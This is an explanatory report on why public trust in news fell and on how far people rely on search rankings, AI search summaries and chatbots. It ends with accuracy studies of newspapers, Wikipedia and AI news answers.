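Single scandals explain only a small part of the fall in trust, so researchers have looked for gradual causes. They have studied politicians' attacks on the press, competition between outlets, distrust of politics in general, and the move from television to social media.

### Politicians' attacks and tabloid coverage

The political scientist Jonathan Ladd attributes most of the decline in Americans' trust in news to two changes outside journalism. In the mid-twentieth century, the two parties were less hostile to each other and news outlets faced little competition. A 1956 study that Ladd cites found that 66% of Americans thought newspapers were fair, according to Salon's *Why everyone hates the media* (2011). If the mid-century conditions were unusual, the high trust of that period was too.

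Ladd (2012) argues in *Why Don't People Trust the Media Anymore?* that as the American parties moved apart, the stakes of elections rose. This gave party leaders a reason to discredit the mainstream press, because voters who disbelieve the evening news are harder for the other side to win over. Cable and the internet meanwhile gave those voters other sources of news. Republicans adopted the tactic first and still use it most. Vice President Spiro Agnew, a Republican, began a series of speeches against the big news organisations in 1969.

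Ladd used the General Social Survey to test a simpler explanation, that Americans lost faith in institutions of every kind. Between 1973 and 2010, confidence in the press fell notably more than average confidence in the other institutions in the survey. Gallup's figures since 1998 show newspapers losing no more confidence than many other institutions, but most of the fall in confidence in the press had happened by then.

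Ladd also ran survey experiments, which randomly vary what respondents read before they rate the news media. Reminding people of tabloid coverage, such as the weeks of television about the death of the model Anna Nicole Smith in 2007, lowered their opinion of the media regardless of their politics. Reminders of "horse-race" coverage, which focuses on who is ahead in an election, had the same effect on politically aware people of both parties. Criticism from politicians could have a strong effect, depending on the respondent's party, ideology and education. Negative news in general had no detectable effect.

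Random assignment makes this good evidence that politicians' attacks can lower trust, at least for the few minutes a survey takes. It can't show how long the effect lasts or how much of the forty-year decline the attacks explain. Attacks by Republican leaders also don't explain the early part of that decline well, because confidence in the press fell among Democrats too. In the General Social Survey, the gap between the parties stayed much smaller than the drop within each. *Sowing Distrust of the News Media as an Electoral Strategy*, a review of this research, separates a general decline that began in the 1970s from a split between the parties since 2000. It still names criticism by politicians and pundits as the largest cause, but the case for that is stronger for the years since 2000.

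### Competition between outlets

Like party leaders, new outlets had a reason to attack the mainstream press. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Media Mistrust Has Been Growing for Decades* describes how they built their brands by attacking the credibility of older outlets. The right-wing site Breitbart, for example, had a section for this called "Big Journalism". Ladd notes that as more outlets gained political reputations, Democrats and Republicans increasingly chose different ones. This may explain why Republicans in 2017 rated their own news sources far above "the news media", which to many of them meant other people's sources.

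The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Nearly all of the fall in strong confidence recorded by the General Social Survey had happened by 1993, before Fox News and MSNBC started in the mid-1990s and websites followed. Only talk radio and earlier cable channels could have contributed to it. The argument also rests on history rather than on any measurement of competition.

### Trust in politics across 45 countries

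Hanitzsch, Van Dalen and Steindl (2018), in *Caught in the Nexus*, compared countries using the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which ask how much confidence people have in "the press". Between each country's first survey and its latest, in 2010–14, confidence fell in 24 of 45 countries and rose in 14. It rose most in Japan, from 53% to 74%. The largest fall was in the United States, from 56% in 1990 to 23% in 2011. Most of that fall had happened by the next survey a few years after 1990, which found 29%. This early drop, in years that Gallup missed, supports the General Social Survey's evidence of a sharp fall in the early 1990s.

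The researchers then used answers from about 62,600 people in 52 countries to look for what predicted trust in the press. The strongest predictor by far was political trust, meaning confidence in parliament, the government and political parties. People one standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) above average in political trust were about 0.4 standard deviations above average in press trust, after the researchers allowed for age, education, newspaper reading and other factors. The figure for newspaper reading, the next strongest predictor, was below 0.07.

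Press trust and political trust also changed together, with a correlation across countries of 0.61 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This doesn't show which caused which, because each survey questioned different people. Hanitzsch and colleagues suspect that growing hostility to elites caused both changes, but they had no measure of it. Where the government controls the press, people may also see the press and the government as much the same thing, and the link was strongest in Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan. But the link was also among the stronger ones in the United States, so this can't be the whole explanation.

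Countries that became more polarised did not lose more trust in the press (the correlation was 0.08), which seems to contradict Ladd. But the study measured polarisation by how widely the public disagreed about economic questions such as income equality and state ownership, whereas Ladd's argument is about conflict between party leaders. That conflict can grow while voters' economic views stay the same.

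### The move from television to social media

*The link between changing news use and trust*, by Fletcher, Andı and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to separate these causes. It uses the Reuters Institute's surveys from 2015 to 2023, which asked 667,001 people in 46 countries the same question. On a scale of 1 to 5, average agreement with the institute's statement about trusting most news fell by only about 0.08 over the period. Trust declined in 24 countries, rose in 13 and showed no clear trend in nine.

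They compared each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences between, say, Finland and Greece could not produce the result. Trust was lower in years when fewer people used television news and more people got news from social media. A fall of 10 percentage points in the share using television news went with a fall of 0.077 in the trust score, and a rise of 10 points in the share using social media for news went with a fall of 0.057. In the United States, weekly use of television news fell from 64% to 48% between 2015 and 2023, while use of social media for news rose from 40% to 48%. The model therefore implies:

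*change in trust = 0.77 × (0.48 − 0.64) − 0.57 × (0.48 − 0.40) ≈ −0.12 − 0.05 = −0.17*

This is about the same as 17 people in every 100 moving one step down the five-step scale.

The model also included political polarisation, media bias and press freedom. Trust was lower in years when a country was more polarised than usual, but media bias and press freedom made no clear difference. The findings held after allowing for confidence in government, the factor closest to Hanitzsch's explanation. Changes in news use therefore seem to matter in addition to politics. Google and Meta helped fund the research, though its result for social media was unfavourable to them.

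Fletcher and colleagues suggest several reasons why the mix of media people use might affect their trust in news. Television viewers get to know newsreaders, and in many countries broadcasters try to be impartial. Social media users see news next to rumours and to comments that ridicule it. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people trusted the same stories less when they came through Facebook.

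However, people may stop watching television news because they no longer trust it, and annual surveys cannot show which change came first. Some other event could also cause both changes. Television news use and trust rose together in the first year of the coronavirus pandemic, when frightened people had reasons to watch more and perhaps to trust more. The study starts in 2015, so it cannot explain the much larger fall in Americans' trust before then, when television was the dominant source of news.

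### The partisan gap in 2025 and 2026

American surveys from the past two years allow a test of the partisan explanation. In Gallup's series, Republicans' trust in the mass media fell from 52% in the late 1990s to its low in 2025, Fischer reported. In 2026 it was higher than at any time in the previous decade. Democrats' trust peaked at 76% in 2018 and was 50% in 2026. The gap between the parties shrank from 43 points in 2025 to 28 in 2026.

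Pew's and YouGov's surveys do not show the same change. The table shows both alongside Gallup's. YouGov's figures are average net scores across 48 named outlets.

| Measure | Republicans, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2025 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: trust in the mass media | 8% | 22% | 51% | 50% |
| Pew: trust in national news organisations | 44% | 50% | 69% | 73% |
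| YouGov: average net trust in named outlets | −1 | −6 | +31 | +25 |

YouGov polled in May 2026 and the others in September, so Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer. They may instead have begun to picture different outlets when Gallup asks about "the mass media", without trusting any of them more. The gap narrowed by only two points in Pew's polling, so the evidence that it closed sharply comes only from Gallup.

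Ladd's theory predicts that Republicans will trust the media less while their leaders attack it. Pew's older figures, which Eddy reports, fit this prediction well. Republicans' trust in national news fell from 70% to 56% between February 2016 and March 2017, as Donald Trump campaigned and took office denouncing "fake news", while Democrats' trust hardly changed. By June 2021, Republicans' trust had fallen to 35%, and the gap between the parties had grown from 13 points to 43.

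Trump's attacks explain the recent rise less well, because he remained hostile to the press. The White House banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico a few days after Gallup finished its interviews. Republicans may trust institutions more when their party governs. Gallup found that their average confidence in American institutions rose significantly in 2025, while Democrats' fell to its lowest since 1979. But Republicans' trust in the media was at a record low in September 2025, and it had also fallen when Trump first took office. Neither the attacks nor control of the White House can explain the whole pattern.

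### CBS News under new leadership

CBS had the largest change in trust of any single outlet. In YouGov's survey, Democrats' net trust in CBS fell 32 points between 2025 and 2026, while their average for all outlets fell six. By the method used for Dan Rather, the loss particular to CBS is about 26 points.

David Ellison took over Paramount, which owns CBS, after promising the broadcasting regulator an ombudsman to handle complaints of ideological bias. Paramount bought The Free Press, a centre-right news and opinion site, for $150 million, and its founder, Bari Weiss, became editor-in-chief of CBS News. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Weiss herself helped remake the evening news. The new anchor, Tony Dokoupil, hoped to win back people who had lost trust in established news organisations. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that "on too many stories, the press missed the story" because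 journalists had listened too much to advocates and academics.

A writer in Columbia Journalism Review thought the *CBS Evening News* had shifted markedly, seemingly in the Trump administration's favour. TheWrap's *Tony Dokoupil Charts a Trump-Friendly Course for the ‘CBS Evening News’* recalled that the programme had called the attack on the Capitol "a national disgrace" in 2021, and accused it of repeating the White House's version in 2026. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, found changes in the tone and volume of CBS's climate coverage in *CBS’ leadership in broadcast news climate coverage is chipping away*. Concha (2026), in *CBS hired one conservative. The legacy press lost its mind*, mocked the alarm, since CBS had also promoted someone on the left.

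Most of these writers had a political side. The closest to a neutral measurement comes from AllSides, which rates the political lean of news outlets. In December 2025, 382 people from across the political spectrum rated CBS content in a blind survey and placed it left of centre. A politically mixed panel of six agreed. CBS therefore kept the "Lean Left" rating it had held since 2017, though some of the AllSides team noticed hints of a shift towards Israel. The review took place in December and January, so it could have covered little of Dokoupil's work.

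It is therefore unclear how much the coverage changed before Democrats' trust fell. Some may have disliked the coverage, while others may have reacted to the news about Weiss and the new owner. The change had not won over many other people by May 2026. If Democrats made up about 31% of the sample, their 32-point fall accounts for ten of the 12 points that CBS lost overall, so everyone else's opinion must also have fallen slightly on average.

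### Whether distrust is a reasonable response

Another view is that the public has noticed real faults. In Fox News' *Trump sounds off on Kimmel, media credibility amid free speech criticism*, Tim Graham of NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the press, blamed the record low of 2025 on bias against the Trump administration. In the scholarly version of this view, trust depends on how well an institution performs, and people now feel more able to judge that for themselves. Hanitzsch and colleagues doubt that performance is the main cause, but they think too much trust in the media could be as bad for democracy as too little.

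Ladd rejects explanations in which journalists became more arrogant, biased or careless, because he doubts that human nature changes much. This argument is weak because competition can make coverage worse without making journalists worse people, and his own experiments found that tabloid coverage lowers trust. People who think less of the news because it contains more celebrity gossip are responding to a real change.

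Evidence that trust fell because the public became better informed is mixed. In the surveys that Fletcher and colleagues analysed, graduates trusted the news slightly less than other people on average, though most individual surveys showed no clear difference. People more interested in news trusted it more in 91% of the surveys. This makes it less likely that following the news closely lowers trust by exposing its faults, although people who distrust the news may also lose interest in it.

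Repeated accuracy checks of the same outlets would help to decide between the two views. If trust fell mainly in outlets whose error rates had risen, and among supporters of both parties, the public would be responding to performance. If trust fell while error rates stayed the same, and mostly among supporters of politicians who attacked the press, those politicians would be the likelier cause. The Republican rise in Gallup's series looks political by this standard, since Democrats would almost certainly have noticed such a large improvement in the American media's accuracy in one year. But trust also depends on fairness, and Republicans could reasonably have found coverage fairer if it became friendlier to them.

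An experiment could separate judgement of the reporting from party loyalty. Researchers would show people accurate and faulty reports, with the outlet's name on some copies and not on others. Careful sceptics would rate the faulty reports lower with or without the name. People following their party would rate any report lower when it carried the name of an outlet their side disliked. Running the test on CBS reports from before and after Weiss's arrival would show whether Democrats could tell the difference without the logo.

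## Experiments and browsing data on how far people rely on sources

Most of the evidence on why trust fell comes from polls. Experiments and browsing records can show whether people act on a source's information and whether they check it first. Most of this research concerns search engines and AI answers, because software can log every click, while researchers can't easily observe how newspaper readers decide what to believe.

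### Reordered search results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, secretly reordered Google's results while tracking where college students looked on the page. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the extracts under lower links fitted the question better. Students given worse results searched more carefully but did less well than those given normal results. Following Google's ranking usually saves time, because the first result is often good. The students given worse results seem to have sensed that something was wrong but not corrected for it enough.

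*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* repeated the experiment about ten years later with 25 participants. A result's position still affected where people looked more than its relevance did, but relevance now mattered more for what they clicked.

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, tested whether search rankings could change votes as well as clicks. More than 2,000 American volunteers used a mock search engine to help them choose a candidate, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Search Engines Can Sway Undecided Voters*. Some saw rankings that put pages favouring one candidate at the top. These rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups.

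In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig questioned what these percentages mean and how Epstein and the newspapers have quoted them. The 20% is the relative increase in the number of people who choose the favoured candidate. If 50 out of 100 undecided voters preferred her beforehand, 60 do afterwards, so the ranking has changed the minds of ten people, not 20.

Epstein and Robertson also worked out how close an election would have to be for biased rankings to decide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and the shift is 20%:

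*largest lead that biased rankings could overturn = 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1.6%*

Out of 1,000 voters, 80 are online and undecided, with 40 leaning each way. A 20% shift moves eight of the rival's 40 to the favoured candidate, which changes the margin by 16 votes.

This calculation assumes that the shift in the laboratory would survive a real campaign. The volunteers used one search engine once and stated their preference straight afterwards, whereas voters already know something about the candidates and have weeks to hear from opponents, friends and television. Epstein and Robertson partly addressed this by running one experiment with undecided voters during India's 2014 general election, although those voters also used a mock search engine. Epstein's group later reported in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced larger shifts, but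 a campaign exposes voters to content biased in both directions. The experiments show only that a search engine could have some effect if it favoured a candidate, not that any search engine does.

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, by the same group, cites an earlier finding that the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias shifted their opinions even further on average than the rest. They may have noticed it because they read the results more closely, which would also have exposed them to more of the slanted material.

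People check even less when a box above the search results gives a single answer. For *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, researchers gave 213 people biased rankings topped by a biased answer box, and 208 people the same rankings without the box. The group with the box clicked on 21% fewer results. The number choosing the favoured candidate rose by 49% with the box and 44% without it, a difference within sampling error.

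### AI summaries and wrong references

AI summaries answer far more search questions than the answer box did. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran searches from 243 countries and found that Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, had spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on publicly debated issues, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

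Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied what makes people trust AI search summaries. They showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, that Google's AI had written in January 2024. Some saw the text presented as an ordinary search result and others as AI output. All rated it on a 7-point scale that combined accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

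The AI label lowered trust by only 0.04 points, and one of the researchers' statistical checks did not confirm that effect. References raised trust by 0.09 points. When Li and Aral replaced one reference in some answers with a broken or irrelevant link, trust fell by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be at most about 0.05 points, roughly half the gain from references. Participants looked longest at the first answer they saw, but a bad link did not lower their trust in that answer either.

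This is a limited test of wrong references, because each altered answer kept its other links and participants lost nothing by not opening them. Sources may also help, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reported that people relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources. But readers have to read the sources to discover that an answer is wrong, and those who only notice the references will trust the answer more whether the references are good or bad.

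### How explanations inflate confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an AI answer from its explanation alone. Across several experiments, 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, models that are now old, and estimated the probability that each was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

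The researchers also calculated how often participants rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce this result 50% of the time, and participants did it about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the models' explanations did not convey.

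Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence fell when the models opened with phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that expressed doubt only when its internal probability was low, and people's confidence ratings then matched accuracy better. People's own choices did not improve, though, because most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

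The researchers chose many questions on which the models would have low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident in this experiment, even if their expectations suited everyday use. People's weak ability to tell good answers from bad is the more general finding, since it doesn't depend on the overall error rate.

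*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested three ways to help people check AI answers that contained known errors. Some people had the full document, some had a tool that retrieved relevant passages, and some had an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and were about as accurate. People with the AI explanations were also fast, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes, apparently most of all with long answers.

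### When users see the AI make a mistake

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often a chatbot gave correct advice and whether users found out. Participants answered 30 hard questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The first four conversations established the chatbot's track record, and the fifth tested its influence.

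| Feedback after each conversation | Followed an adviser with a record of being right | Followed an adviser with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the two advisers were about equally persuasive, since the 10-point difference in the wrong direction was not statistically significant. These participants could not tell that an adviser had misled them four times in a row. Feedback mainly reduced reliance, which started high and fell when people saw errors, rather than starting low and growing as the AI proved reliable. In another experiment with feedback available, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

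Deliberately false arguments are an extreme case, because ordinary chatbots are not designed to mislead. The questions were also hard enough that earlier volunteers had done no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to rely on. But people often consult a chatbot because they know little about a subject, and many never find out whether the answer was right.

Access to AI can also make people think they know something when they do not. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used six film questions chosen to be hard for people and likely to make the AI invent answers. People who could consult the AI were less willing to answer "I don't know" than people who could not, even when its advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

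Experiments disagree about how fast reliance recovers after a visible mistake. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people trusted the AI less on the next task after its advice had made their answer worse, but their trust rose over time as they saw it perform well. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reported slower recovery when the AI had been confident and wrong, with as few as five such errors lowering trust over many later interactions. When the errors were confined to one type of question, people lost trust mainly in answers of that type rather than in the whole system, as Lee and See recommended.

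An explanation can speed up the recovery of trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot broke the trust of 38 participants partway through a series of interactions. Four ratings after the drop, participants who had received an explanation from the robot had nearly returned to their earlier level of trust, averaging 7.9. Those without an explanation had recovered only partly, to 6.2. The sample is small, and trusting a robot is not the same as relying on its answers. The researchers also counted recovery in interactions rather than days, so their results cannot show whether someone who caught a chatbot in an error would check its answers days later.

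Users may also blame someone other than the AI for an error. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people judged human advisers who worked with an AI assistant. When there were errors, people lost trust mainly in the human adviser.

### Clicks on real search pages

Browsing records avoid the artificial tasks of these experiments. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults throughout March 2025. In April, the researchers reran the participants' 68,879 distinct Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary.

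People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The researchers may have misclassified a few pages, since Google may have changed some between March and April. A larger problem is that Google shows summaries mostly for questions and long searches, which people might abandon more often anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the difference remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they did not claim that the summaries caused it.

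Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this with random assignment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In early 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed Google's AI summaries for one group and moved the other results up, while another group saw normal search pages. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The table shows the study's results for searches that triggered a summary beside Pew's.

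| Evidence | What people did | With AI summary | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing records, March 2025 | Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Browsing records, March 2025 | Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |
| Randomised experiment, early 2026 | Clicked through to outside websites | 0.38 clicks per search | 0.61 clicks per search |
| Randomised experiment, early 2026 | Visited no outside website | 72% of searches | 54% of searches |

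The summaries reduce clicks by about 38% when they appear. Agarwal and Sen later put the figure at 39.8%. Summaries lower down the page had no effect on clicks, so the top position matters here as it did for Pan's students.

Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean people are worse informed. Someone who finds a shop's opening hours in a summary has no reason to open another page. Search engineers call this good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to the ranking of results that reduced a click-based measure while predicted good abandonment rose. Agarwal and Sen, however, found no sign of a benefit in their study, where people with and without summaries were equally satisfied with Google and found information equally easily.

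### Click-throughs from chatbots

The Digital News Report covers more countries but relies on what people say they do. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media.

These are shares of all respondents, including people who never use the service for news. Only 9% used chatbots for news in those markets, so the 4% could not have been higher than 9% even if every user always clicked through. Among users the share is much larger:

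*share of chatbot news users who often click through = 4% ÷ 9% ≈ 44%*

Rounding makes this imprecise. If about half of respondents get news from social media, as in the institute's wider sample, around a third of those users would say they click through. Chatbot users may therefore be at least as likely to say so. They were also more likely than search or social media users to say they clicked through to verify the news or learn about its source.

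The 44% seems high next to the browsing records of Shi and colleagues, in which only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to an outside website. But most ChatGPT sessions probably have nothing to do with news, and the few people who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in it. People may also overstate how often they check because checking sounds responsible.

### Where behaviour and surveys disagree

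How much people say they trust AI predicts little about how they use its answers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI summaries reduced clicks among participants with high and low prior trust in AI-generated information, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time on them, but trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports an experiment on attitudes to a voting reform in which people with more prior trust in AI were less swayed by biased AI information.

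Polls on trust are a weak guide to reliance partly because their questions are about AI in general, whereas people rely on a particular answer because it is at the top of the page or because checking it would take ten minutes. Trust better predicts who will take up a new tool. The Reuters Institute found a closer link between trust and use for chatbots than for social media, which people often open for other reasons.

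Harm from wrong answers depends mainly on how many of them people act on. Suppose two hypothetical chatbots each answer 1,000 questions and get 10% wrong. In a poll, 60% of people trust the first and 30% trust the second. But users act without checking on 40% of the first chatbot's answers and 80% of the second's, because the second comes built into their phones. If errors are equally common among the answers they act on, users act on 40 wrong answers from the first chatbot and 80 from the second, so a regulator who relied on the poll would focus on the less harmful one.

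Behaviour is therefore the better guide to this kind of harm, but clicks are a crude measure of it because they don't distinguish a satisfied user from a careless one. The most useful measure is how often people accept answers that researchers know to be wrong, such as the 48% in Jones's experiment without feedback. None of these studies followed participants long enough to record actual harm, so this ranking of the measures is a judgement. Surveys may be better for detecting under-trust. If people ignore accurate vaccine advice because they distrust its source, the harm comes from something they did not do, which browsing records will rarely show.

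## Accuracy checks, from newspapers to AI answers

To tell whether people trust a source too much or too little, researchers need a count of its mistakes as well as a survey. They have counted mistakes in newspapers since 1920 and in AI answers many times since 2024, but much less often in broadcasting, search engines and social media.

### The New York Times on the Russian Revolution

In *A Test of the News*, Lippmann and Merz (1920) examined several thousand New York Times articles on the Russian Revolution, from more than 1,000 issues published between March 1917 and March 1920. They chose the Times for its high reputation and the revolution because it aroused strong passions. They compared the coverage only with main events that nobody disputed by 1920, and asked whether it would have led a reader to expect roughly what then happened.

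The New York Times reported atrocities that never took place, and it reported 91 times, or at least three times a month, that the Bolshevik government was close to collapse. Lippmann and Merz blamed wishful thinking more than deliberate lying. "The chief censor and the chief propagandist were hope and fear," they wrote. They also thought reporters had relied too much on officials and on members of the old Russian nobility.

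This is strong evidence about one subject, but it isn't an error rate. Lippmann and Merz picked a story that American journalists were unlikely to cover impartially, so the result is weak evidence about the paper's reports of fires or cotton prices. They published in the New Republic, a magazine Lippmann had helped to found, but anyone with a file of the Times could repeat their count. No poll from 1920 shows how much readers believed the coverage.

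### Asking the people in the story

Mitchell Charnley introduced the method that most later researchers used. In 1936 he clipped 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and asked people cited in them to mark any mistakes. His results cover 591 stories, 46% of which contained at least one error, according to a table of eight such studies reproduced by the journalist Jonathan Stray.

Scott Maier, who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon, published the largest study in 2005. In 2002 and 2003 he surveyed 4,800 people about stories in 14 American newspapers, and the 3,287 who answered found errors in 61% of the stories.

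The rise in American error rates that Porlezza and Russ-Mohl describe, from 46% to 61%, comes largely from a change in what researchers counted. Charnley asked only about factual mistakes, such as wrong names, numbers, dates and quotations. Since 1967 researchers have also counted "subjective" errors, such as a missing fact or an exaggerated story. If only factual mistakes are counted, Maier's figure is 48%, two points above Charnley's almost seventy years earlier.

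*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that, according to news sources, 21% of the American stories misquoted someone, 15% had a wrong headline and 28% left out something essential. The sources did not consider most errors serious, and rated the factual ones 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

The people in a story know how to spell their own names and what they told the reporter, but they may call an accurate quotation a mistake because it embarrasses them. Tillinghast, a journalism professor whose research was funded by the newspaper publishers' association, found that between half and two-thirds of the errors sources reported were matters of judgement. Reporters often insisted that the disputed stories were right. An Irish study in 2009 suggests that sources don't greatly inflate the count. Its researchers checked 54 newspaper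 items themselves and found errors in 29 of them, or 54%. Only 3.4% of the people who answered the study's questionnaire rated the errors they found as serious.

Newspapers seldom told their readers about these mistakes. Maier followed up 1,220 stories with factual errors and found that almost 98% never received a correction, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). Some sources may not have reported the mistakes, and some editors may have ignored the reports they received.

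### Newspaper errors and trust at the time

In February 2003, while Maier's research was under way, 39% of Americans told Gallup that news organisations get the facts straight. In a 2009 Pew survey, 29% said so, and 63% said stories were often inaccurate.

Whether this was under-trust depends on the unit. If nearly half of all stories contain a factual error, "often inaccurate" is a fair description. But a story contains many statements, and Maier's sources found an average of 1.36 errors in each, including the subjective ones. Suppose that a typical story makes 20 statements that someone could check:

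*share of statements without an error = 1 − (1.36 ÷ 20) ≈ 93%*

A reader would have been about right to expect a small mistake in any given story, but badly wrong to disbelieve most of what the paper printed as a result.

The error counts also give little support to the idea that confidence in newspapers fell because they became less accurate. Factual errors were about as common in 2002–03 as in 1936. Studies that also counted subjective errors found errors in 47% of stories in 1980 and 61% in Maier's sample, and confidence in newspapers fell over the same period. But factual error rates among Maier's 14 papers ranged from 42% to 57%, so the choice of newspapers could account for much of that difference.

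Trust did not follow accuracy across countries either. When Porlezza and colleagues repeated the study in 2008, Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories, more than the American sources did, yet rated their newspapers' credibility higher, at 5.5 out of 7 against 5.1. About half of the Swiss sources replied. Italian sources found factual errors in 52% of stories, but that figure is only a rough indication because just 15% of them replied.

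Within each country, people who found more errors trusted the newspaper less. In the American data, the correlation between the number of factual errors and the paper's credibility was −0.24, which is fairly weak. Part of this correlation may exist because people who dislike a newspaper look harder for its mistakes.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia, an online encyclopaedia that almost anyone can edit, opened in 2001. In May 2005 an anonymous user edited its biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor who had once worked for Robert Kennedy, to falsely link him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim stayed on the site for about four months, and Seigenthaler described the experience in USA Today that November. The user then confessed, saying he had meant it as a joke, and Wikipedia stopped unregistered users from creating articles in English.

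In December 2005 the journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica. Nature's staff sent pairs of science entries to experts without revealing which encyclopaedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, an average of about four and three per entry. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors. Britannica objected that Nature had sent out some entries in edited form and counted defensible statements as mistakes, but Nature stood by its results.

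The Seigenthaler biography and the Nature comparison are compatible, because many knowledgeable volunteers watch a science entry, while hardly anyone may look at a retired editor's biography. Nature's figures therefore probably overstate the accuracy of Wikipedia as a whole, and they describe the site only as it was in 2005.

In 2014 YouGov found that 64% of Britons trusted Wikipedia authors to tell the truth, compared with 61% for BBC journalists and 83% for Britannica authors. That is a high rating for a site that teachers had warned pupils against. Wikipedia is often given as an example of trust that rose slowly after a poor start, but nobody seems to have asked the same question in 2005, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

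The evidence that trust in Wikipedia started low comes from complaints by teachers, librarians and rival editors, which the general public may never have shared. Pew found that the share of American internet users who consulted Wikipedia grew from 36% in 2007 to 53% in 2010, but people can look something up on a site they only half believe. A slow rise in trust is plausible, but these figures cannot confirm it.

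### The broadcasters' study of AI answers

Early checks of AI answers were small. During the 2024 British general election, academics judged 78% of ChatGPT-4o's answers to election questions correct, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*.

The largest check by journalists came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants 30 common news questions in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They used the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each.

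They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included links that did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies, which could materially mislead a reader, affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37%. All four had similar rates of significant inaccuracies, from 18% to 22%.

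Many inaccuracies came from old information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, though he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. The assistants did better on questions with settled answers. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

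The broadcasters have a stake in the results because AI answers compete with their websites for readers, and the report recommends that regulators consider how to make public broadcasters' content easier to find in AI assistants. Their journalists also did not rate any human work by the same standard, so the study has no human benchmark. However, hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one over another, the questions came from real searches, and editors checked every significant fault.

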